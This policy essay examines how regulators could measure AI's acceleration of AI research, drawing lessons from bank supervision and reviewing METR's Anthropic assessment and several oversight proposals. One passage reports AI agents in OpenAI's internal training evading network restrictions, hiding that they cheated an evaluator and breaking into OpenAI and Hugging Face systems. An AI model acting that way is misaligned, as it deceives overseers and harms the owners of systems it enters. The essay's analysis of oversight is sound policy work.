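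The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues report that AI generated 50% of new code at Google by early 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in a post that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, also argues that growth in Anthropic's code output overstates the gain in research speed. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

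OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI agents alone.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys are meant to measure AI's overall effect on research by asking researchers how much it helps them. OpenAI asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up, in a hypothetical trade, to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team.

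People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the results showed little, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

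Even accurate survey results have to be converted into a rate of progress, and there is no agreed way to do this. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion and puts the requirement at about fivefold, which would make a fourfold gain almost enough.

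### Task length, efficiency and the choice of scale

Outsiders can run some tests without the developers' internal data. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the test tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

The test is running out of hard tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. To test for a 100-hour horizon, evaluators would need tasks of that length with checkable answers, and people to attempt them for comparison. Fifty such tasks with one human attempt each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement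 is also becoming more difficult.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same level of performance. If one method takes 9 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model to a given standard, and a newer method takes 3 × 10^25, efficiency has tripled. This comes closer to measuring research output than counts of code or experiments do, but calculating it requires knowing how much compute each model used, which developers rarely disclose.

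In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Overestimating compute makes research look slower than it is. An outsider who thought the newer model in the example used 6 × 10^25 operations would calculate an efficiency gain of 1.5 times instead of three.

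Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki had proposed that each developer commit not to cross certain loss limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. It is hard to make loss look better by training a model for a particular exam. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model can become much better at research while its loss stays the same.

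All claims about the pace of progress also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model passes 50% of a test one year, 75% the next and 87.5% the year after. Progress has halved if it is measured in percentage points, from 25 points to 12.5, but it is steady if it is measured by the failure rate, which halves each year. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim such as "twice as fast" needs a scale with even units, and that no existing measure of AI ability has them.

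Developers and evaluators mostly track AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best models' scores on the index started to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links the change to a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. Progress can thus nearly double for reasons other than AI doing the research, so a regulator can learn little from an acceleration figure without knowing the cause.

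### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic see or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

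In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident of this in an unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR, which read the unpublished version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

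The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more, as METR suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make this estimate because it had unusual access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff worked inside the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on compute, staffing, AI use and unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

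METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
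| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The choice of method changed the result at least as much as statistical noise did. Including unreleased models also affected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump with one model, Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation, and only Anthropic and METR had them.

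METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that compute for experiments also matters. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For labour alone to make progress 1.9 times as fast, researchers and AI agents together would have to do 3.2 times as much work. If Anthropic also doubled its compute for experiments, they would have to do only 1.8 times as much. Tadepalli estimates that in that case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

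The disagreement is partly about how to count the extra compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, as Tadepalli says, so AI is indirectly responsible for some of that compute. But the distinction between compute and labour matters for policy, because a government could slow AI research by limiting chips if experiments need a lot of compute, and this would work less well if progress depends almost entirely on labour.

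Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence supports Cotra's view on the pace of well-specified tasks, where the central estimate is 1.9 and the policy's threshold is two. The evidence is weaker on overall progress, which the policy refers to, because benchmarks mostly consist of problems with clear answers.

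### Can AI do research without a clear answer?

A regulator can learn little from most tests about open-ended research, where answers are hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies and argues that tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement have concentrated on narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, not coming up with research ideas and ranking them. They also mention early evidence that AI systems have, in some cases, predicted better than human experts which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks.

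Two case studies cannot establish how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. OpenAI staff complained about agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A test of research judgment from a few months ago may therefore understate what the newest models can do, and most tests that keep up with new models measure something easier than judgment.

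### Who may see the figures

No public authority yet receives acceleration figures as a matter of routine. The table sets out what some of the main bodies can see and why:

| Who | Basis for access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Technical documents on request. It can also test a model itself, if necessary with access to source code |
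| California's Office of Emergency Services | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 | Reports of serious incidents, and regular summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally |
| New York State | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers |
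| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Models that developers provide for testing |
| METR and other evaluators | Agreements with developers | Whatever the developer agrees to show |

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and its preamble says the duties on model providers should not apply to some purely internal uses. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no power over a model used only by its own researchers, which is the kind most likely to be speeding up research.

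California's law covers internal use, but it defines catastrophic risk in terms of outcomes such as mass casualties or a model escaping its developer's control. It does not require a company to report that its research has doubled in speed. New York's law follows California's closely.

Government institutes have expertise but depend on developers' cooperation. The UK institute paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about automation and how to test for it, as AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* describes. METR works with the institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles the Act.

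OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That access would be an improvement on METR's visit, when the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

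Under the offer, the company decides what is published. In the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's February risk report had also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

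Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding research secrets from the public is sensible, since publishing them could speed up the race that the assessment is meant to monitor, but this doesn't justify withholding them from a government office that can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments instead routinely collect certain figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. These figures could include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls, the division of compute between uses, and the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than staff.

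### What a compute threshold misses

Several of these laws use training compute to identify which models need attention. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and California counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original run. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

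Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, so the higher threshold already misses important models. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so those models would still fall below the threshold under California's broader count. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it.

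If so, Anthropic remains subject to California's law, which applies to any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. But some duties depend on the individual model. Companies must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, which the law defines by training compute, so a company could release a model below the threshold that leads the world on some tasks without publishing a report.

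The EU's lower threshold will last longer, but any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train today will take 2 × 10^25 next year and about 7 × 10^24 the year after, which would put an equally capable model below the EU's threshold.

backslashN draws a wider conclusion about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Some plans would let developers publish their research advances, on the theory that only monitored clusters would be big enough to exploit them. With chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 23,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is far smaller than the largest data centres, and a government that watched only the giants could overlook it.

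A training threshold also doesn't count the compute that goes into research. A developer might run thousands of experiments, each far below any legal threshold, and discover a method that makes its next model much better. If Tadepalli is right about how much those experiments contribute, regulators would learn more about acceleration from a developer's total research compute than from the size of its largest training run. Anthropic's three proposed measures include compute allocation, but no law yet requires its competitors to report it.

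## What the banking record does and does not teach AI regulators

Bank supervisors needed data about a bank, the skill to interpret it and the standing to make the bank change its behavior. A regulator who wants to know how fast AI is speeding up AI research needs the same things. The table compares each of the main banking cases with the closest situation in AI at the end of 2026.

| Banking case | What the supervisor had and lacked | Closest situation in AI |
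|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk models, 1996 | Each bank's figures and count of exceptions, but little skill to judge the models behind them | No authority receives a regular series of acceleration figures. Developers publish them when they choose |
| SEC and Bear Stearns | Plenty of data, a team of three for the firm, and authority that depended on the firm's consent | METR worked inside Anthropic by agreement, and Anthropic could redact the findings |
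| OTS and AIG | Some authority over the whole group, but almost nobody who understood the swaps | California receives summaries of developers' risk assessments, which need not say how fast research is moving |
| FSA and Northern Rock | Full legal power over a bank to which it assigned too few people | The European Commission can fine developers, but its powers mainly cover models on the market |
| Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank | Data, skill and power, but slow decisions | No AI regulator has all three |

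One banking agency usually had most of the legal power and information it needed, whereas in AI these are split among different bodies. The Commission has legal power but does not routinely receive acceleration figures, while METR has seen the figures but has no power over the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split, in which companies build and decide, evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

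The lack of data is the easiest gap for a legislature to close, though developers required to report would still choose much of what they report. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

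Giving regulators the skill to interpret evidence is harder than giving them access to it. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Even a regulator with every file might therefore have no one better informed to ask.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks' estimates could eventually be checked against outcomes. Daily trading results tested value-at-risk models, and defaults revealed errors in the German banks' loan estimates once economists had pooled several years of data. No comparable outcome tests a claim that AI has made research 1.9 times as fast, because checking it would require knowing how fast the same company would have moved without AI.

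A forecast is the nearest substitute. In January a developer could predict its models' test scores for July, and the regulator could compare the two. Repeating this every six months would give two results a year, or ten if five developers take part. A run of good forecasts would show that a developer understands its own progress, but not that AI caused that progress.

AI developers also have different incentives from banks. A bank saved capital by understating its risk, so supervisors knew to adjust its estimates upward, as the Basel Committee's multiplier of three did. An AI developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its research is accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market, and investors will pay more for a company whose research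 is accelerating. But a company whose safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup has a reason to report slightly less than two. METR's reasonable alternative calculations ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could give investors a high figure and regulators a low one without inventing either.

This balance will probably shift once a law penalizes high figures. German banks underestimated risk mainly on loans where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Regulators therefore have a reason to collect developers' figures and definitions now, as a baseline, while high figures carry no legal penalty. Even with a baseline, it will be difficult to tell real changes in the figures from changes that merely suit the developer. Anthropic expects its own measures to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

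Capital also has an accounting definition, which AI capability lacks. Capital equals assets minus debts, so a bank that overstates its capital by $1 billion must also overstate an asset or hide a debt, and an auditor can look for either. Mehta (2026) concedes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal that borrows heavily from the Basel rules, that AI has "no accounting identity to audit". The advantage for bank auditors has limits. Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet lawfully left out losses almost as large as its equity, although outsiders could find those losses in the notes and subtract them.

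Mehta lists two further gaps. No market continuously prices the risk a developer poses, whereas the extra interest investors demanded on Bear Stearns's bonds signaled risk that its official capital ratio did not show. A share price for Anthropic would not fill the gap, because it would mostly reflect expected profit, which acceleration raises. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can contain a failure by lending. The Federal Reserve could offer AIG $85 billion in a day, but no institution could respond in the same way to a harmful AI system that had spread.

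Finally, AI changes within months. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. The European Central Bank took about five years to review banks' models, and the Federal Reserve spent more than six months drafting an enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed before signing it. AI's speed also helps regulators in one way. Agents finish large numbers of tasks every week, so evidence about their abilities accumulates much faster than evidence about mortgage defaults, which may not appear until a recession.

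### Giving every developer the same tasks

Before Basel II took effect, American regulators asked several banks about mortgages with identical features and got materially different answers. AI regulators could run a similar test by giving every developer the same research tasks, compute budget and grading rule. The results would be comparable across companies, unlike OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26%.

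How many tasks would they need? Suppose a regulator tests a developer's agents in two rounds, with fresh tasks each time, and compares the success rates *p₁* and *p₂*. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). With *p̄* as the average of the two rates, the number of tasks per round is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

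For a rise from 23% to 46%, *p̄* is 0.345. The bracket comes to 1.87, its square is 3.48, and dividing by 0.23² gives 66 tasks. Smaller changes need many more:

| Change in success rate | Tasks per round | Grading time per round, at half an hour a task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% to 46% | 66 | 33 hours |
| 46% to 56% | about 390 | 195 hours |
| 46% to 51% | about 1,570 | 785 hours |

The regulator has to grade both rounds, so one person would need nearly two working weeks to confirm a change as large as the one OpenAI reported. Confirming a five-point change would take that person nearly ten months per developer.

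Acceleration is even harder to detect because it is a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the success rate rises from 46% to 51% in one period and to 61% in the next, so the gain doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. To distinguish this from steady progress, the regulator has to compare three rounds of about 4,700 tasks each. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If they come in groups of ten from the same project, and successes within a project have a correlation of even 0.1, the regulator needs 1.9 times as many tasks.

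Reusing the same tasks in both rounds would help. If 10% of tasks go from failure to success between rounds and 5% go the other way, about 470 tasks are enough to detect the five-point rise in the success rate. But developers could learn the tasks and train on them, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself on machines whose data the developer cannot read.

The larger drawback of common tasks is that they favour work that can be graded. Kinniment and colleagues warn that skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even on public models. Comparing results on identical tasks also could not reveal a mistake in the tasks themselves, just as comparing each bank with the median could not reveal an error that most banks shared.

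A larger sample does not remove selection bias either. OpenAI's records probably contain far more than 1,570 sessions, but its researchers chose which work to delegate. OpenAI says that overall progress will probably increase more slowly than its measures of researchers' activity.

### A number the developer cannot adjust

The leverage ratio predicted which large banks would fail in 2007 and 2008 better than the risk-weighted ratio did, and a bank could not improve its leverage ratio by revising a risk estimate. The closest equivalent in AI is the total compute a developer devotes to research. Regulators could check this figure against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud providers' bills. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers a cap on this compute to rules that block models that reach a certain level of capability.

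Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a weaker basis for a regulatory limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but says a limit based on loss would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Loss also depends on which text the company uses to test the model, though a regulator could solve that problem by testing on its own secret text.

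A plain compute cap would discourage safety research, much as a leverage ratio discourages holding Treasury bonds, because safety experiments use the same chips as everything else. Exempting safety work would fix this but recreate the problem with risk weights, because someone would have to decide which experiments count as safety, and the developer would know most about them. A cap would also have to fall as research methods improve, or it would gradually stop limiting anything.

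### Does the company use the figure itself?

Bear Stearns's risk managers reported risk with one set of models while its traders hedged with others. An AI regulator can look for the same split. If a company tells the regulator that AI has sped up its research 1.5 times, but budgets for staff and chips as if the speedup were threefold, the budget is probably the better guide. Because developers face pressure both to overstate and to understate the speedup, comparing the figures they give to investors, regulators and their own planners would be more informative than it was in banking.

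The regulator would need access to plans that a company guards closely, and would have to protect them. A match between the figures would not prove much, because UBS ran its business on its own figures and lost over $40 billion.

### Working out how the damage would happen

AIG's model estimated defaults, but AIG ran out of cash because of collateral calls, which the model did not cover. Similarly, even a perfect figure for research acceleration would measure only how fast research is going, while the harm would come from something else, such as agents that escape their controls or reviewers who fall behind.

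According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, one such episode took place between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A regulator that tracked only the pace of research would not have learned about any of this.

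AI regulators can do the equivalent of adding up AIG's possible collateral calls by comparing how fast a developer produces models with how fast reviewers can check them. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and one team needs three months to review each. The team can keep up. If research becomes twice as fast, the developer will produce six models a year while the team can review only four, so the backlog will grow by two models a year. Regulators can work this out without knowing exactly why research sped up.

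This exercise takes staff time, and many of the imagined disasters will never occur. It also requires more guesswork than it would have in 2007, when an OTS examiner could have multiplied $78 billion by a 20% fall in price. There is no similar calculation for escaping AI agents, and a developer can dismiss a scenario as unrealistic, as UBS's staff did.

### Fixing the response in advance

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 formal criticisms outstanding when it failed, and its supervisors were still deciding how to respond. Regulators can avoid that delay by writing down the response beforehand. The 1996 backtesting rule did this for trading models by setting an automatic penalty for those in the red zone.

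It is hard to apply a fixed threshold to an uncertain measure. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, against a threshold of two. A rule that applied only when the central estimate passed two would invite disputes over small differences. A better rule might apply when the top of the range passes two, so that a company could avoid the consequence only by supplying evidence that narrowed the range. Withholding data would then hurt the company. This rule would sometimes penalise a company whose true figure is 1.5, so the consequence should start mild, perhaps with a compulsory outside review, and become stricter as the evidence becomes stronger.

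### Acting on doubt

The SEC's staff had noticed most of Bear Stearns's weaknesses but had no calculation showing that the official capital ratio was wrong. A supervisor who must prove that a model is wrong before acting will usually act too late. AI regulators will lack such proof most of the time, so the law should let them restrict a developer that cannot show its own risk estimate is reliable.

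Mehta warns that a government could use safety reporting to spy on companies, coerce them or punish those out of political favour, and suggests court review and laws that expire unless a legislature renews them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They would also make supervisors record their decisions not to act. That requirement would have been the most useful safeguard at the SEC, because someone would have had to explain in writing why Bear Stearns could go on adding mortgages.

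### Supervisors with the power to stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out three things bank supervisors have: pay that does not come from the firm, a series of increasingly severe measures, and the power to stop an activity.

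Their own design would pay supervisors from a fund that all developers contribute to. A supervisor could halt any action on a published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Every important decision would have a named owner. Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These times would serve as a warning sign rather than a limit, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

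The proposal describes bank supervision more favourably than the record supports. The OTS was funded largely by fees from the firms it supervised and lost money when one left. A pooled fund reduces any one company's influence but still shrinks if a large contributor withdraws. The stop power would also begin as a contract between companies and an independent body, much like the voluntary programme that the SEC ran for Bear Stearns and then abandoned. The proposal acknowledges that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, and calls for legislation later. Until then, it would rely on investors, insurers and cloud providers to insist on supervision. The EU's 2002 directive put similar pressure on American financial groups, and they chose the SEC and the OTS as their supervisors.

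Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that a supervisor may not use its strongest powers. They cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had broad powers and used many of them, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The parts of the proposal that a company could adopt alone are still worth having, because they cost little and would let outsiders see who, if anyone, can say no.

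### A capital ratio for AI

Mehta goes further and tries to build an equivalent of risk-weighted assets. The proposal, published in July 2026, covers AI systems that developers use internally and has two layers. In the first, developers and researchers report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which passes each report to a specialist group that has already planned a response. In the second, three scores determine how much testing, auditing and isolation a system needs.

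The main score, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect. Here are two invented models:

| | Internal research model | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Autonomy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reach | 0.05 | 1.0 |
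| Score | 4.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |

The chatbot scores twice as high, although the research model is more capable, acts more freely and may be building its own successor. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a small minimum for reach, so that an isolated model never scores zero. But the score would still be small, much as UBS's near-zero risk figure was still small after it was tripled. To fix this, assessors would have to count every future model that the research model helps to build as part of its reach, and nobody knows how to put a number on that.

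Another score counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. A thousand hours through the public interface count as 200, and a thousand with full access to the model's internals count as 1,000. The weights are placeholders, but the idea is good because a developer that restricts evaluators' access has to pay for more hours of testing to get the same score. To limit gaming, Mehta would make developers publish two versions of the main score, their own and one from a standard table, which follows the logic of the output floor.

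Mehta states the strongest objection to the scheme, that it could look rigorous and provide false assurance. The scores are "estimates layered on estimates", AI may develop too fast for supervisors' judgment to keep up, and the US agencies chosen to run the scheme have no power to demand reports. Mehta answers that the scores are meant to be tested in a voluntary pilot, which could prove them wrong.

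That is a reasonable answer if the pilot can fail. The fourth impact study of Basel II was also a trial, and the Basel Committee kept the design despite the results. Anyone running an AI pilot should publish in advance which results would end it. The reporting layer could start without the scores.

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for American legislation. The fullest summary is by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

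- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test frontier models, and the government can block both public releases and internal training or use.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI systems from improving themselves without people.
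- Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use addresses much of the criticism that Rosenbacke and colleagues made a month earlier, because American law would then cover the internal models that EU law may exempt. Lifland supports the power, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits, but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions.

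The speed limit is the most original part because it does not depend on measuring acceleration. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. A 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of models improving their successors each year, however fast the research becomes. Like the leverage ratio, the rule is crude and hard to argue with. Its weak point is the word "significantly", since a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones.

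It would also add little delay. Lifland estimates from his model that the wait, applied from January 2027 to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Lifland thinks safety needs years of delay and an agreement with China, and favours pausing AI research first. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

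Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It waits 14 days before letting each new model do research on its successors, and it moved its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Cox said much the same of the SEC's programme when he ended it in September 2008.

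Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation was received coolly outside Anthropic. One academic whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. For now, state law may matter more, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies its law to affect AI rules elsewhere.

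### Entrenchment and false assurance

Sceptics suspect that the leading AI companies want regulation because it would keep them ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation when Amodei made earlier proposals in June, along with the charge that frightening scenarios are marketing. Karpf asks why an industry should police itself when the company proposing the rules is in the lead.

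The banking record gives some support to the suspicion that regulation favors large companies. Large banks had early access to the people who wrote Basel II, only they could easily afford the advanced models, and German banks approved to use their own models took business from smaller ones. But much of this advantage came from the lower capital requirement that approval brought. AI rules without a similar reward would leave only the fixed cost of compliance, which is a heavier burden for smaller companies. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. Mehta would reduce this burden by tying duties to a company's size and capabilities, so that small projects face almost none.

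Amodei's plan also contains provisions that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to let states be stricter in most areas and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both points but still thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. Suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to keep developers from writing the detailed rules, but it does not justify rejecting a waiting period that would also bind Anthropic.

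The more serious objection is that a regulator's approval can give false assurance. Northern Rock raised its dividend within a month of getting its model approved, although the approval covered only the risk that borrowers would default. An AI developer could similarly use a regulator's approval of its acceleration figure to reassure the public about dangers that the figure does not measure. The regulator can avoid some of this by publishing its own estimate, with its range of error, and declining to approve the developer's.
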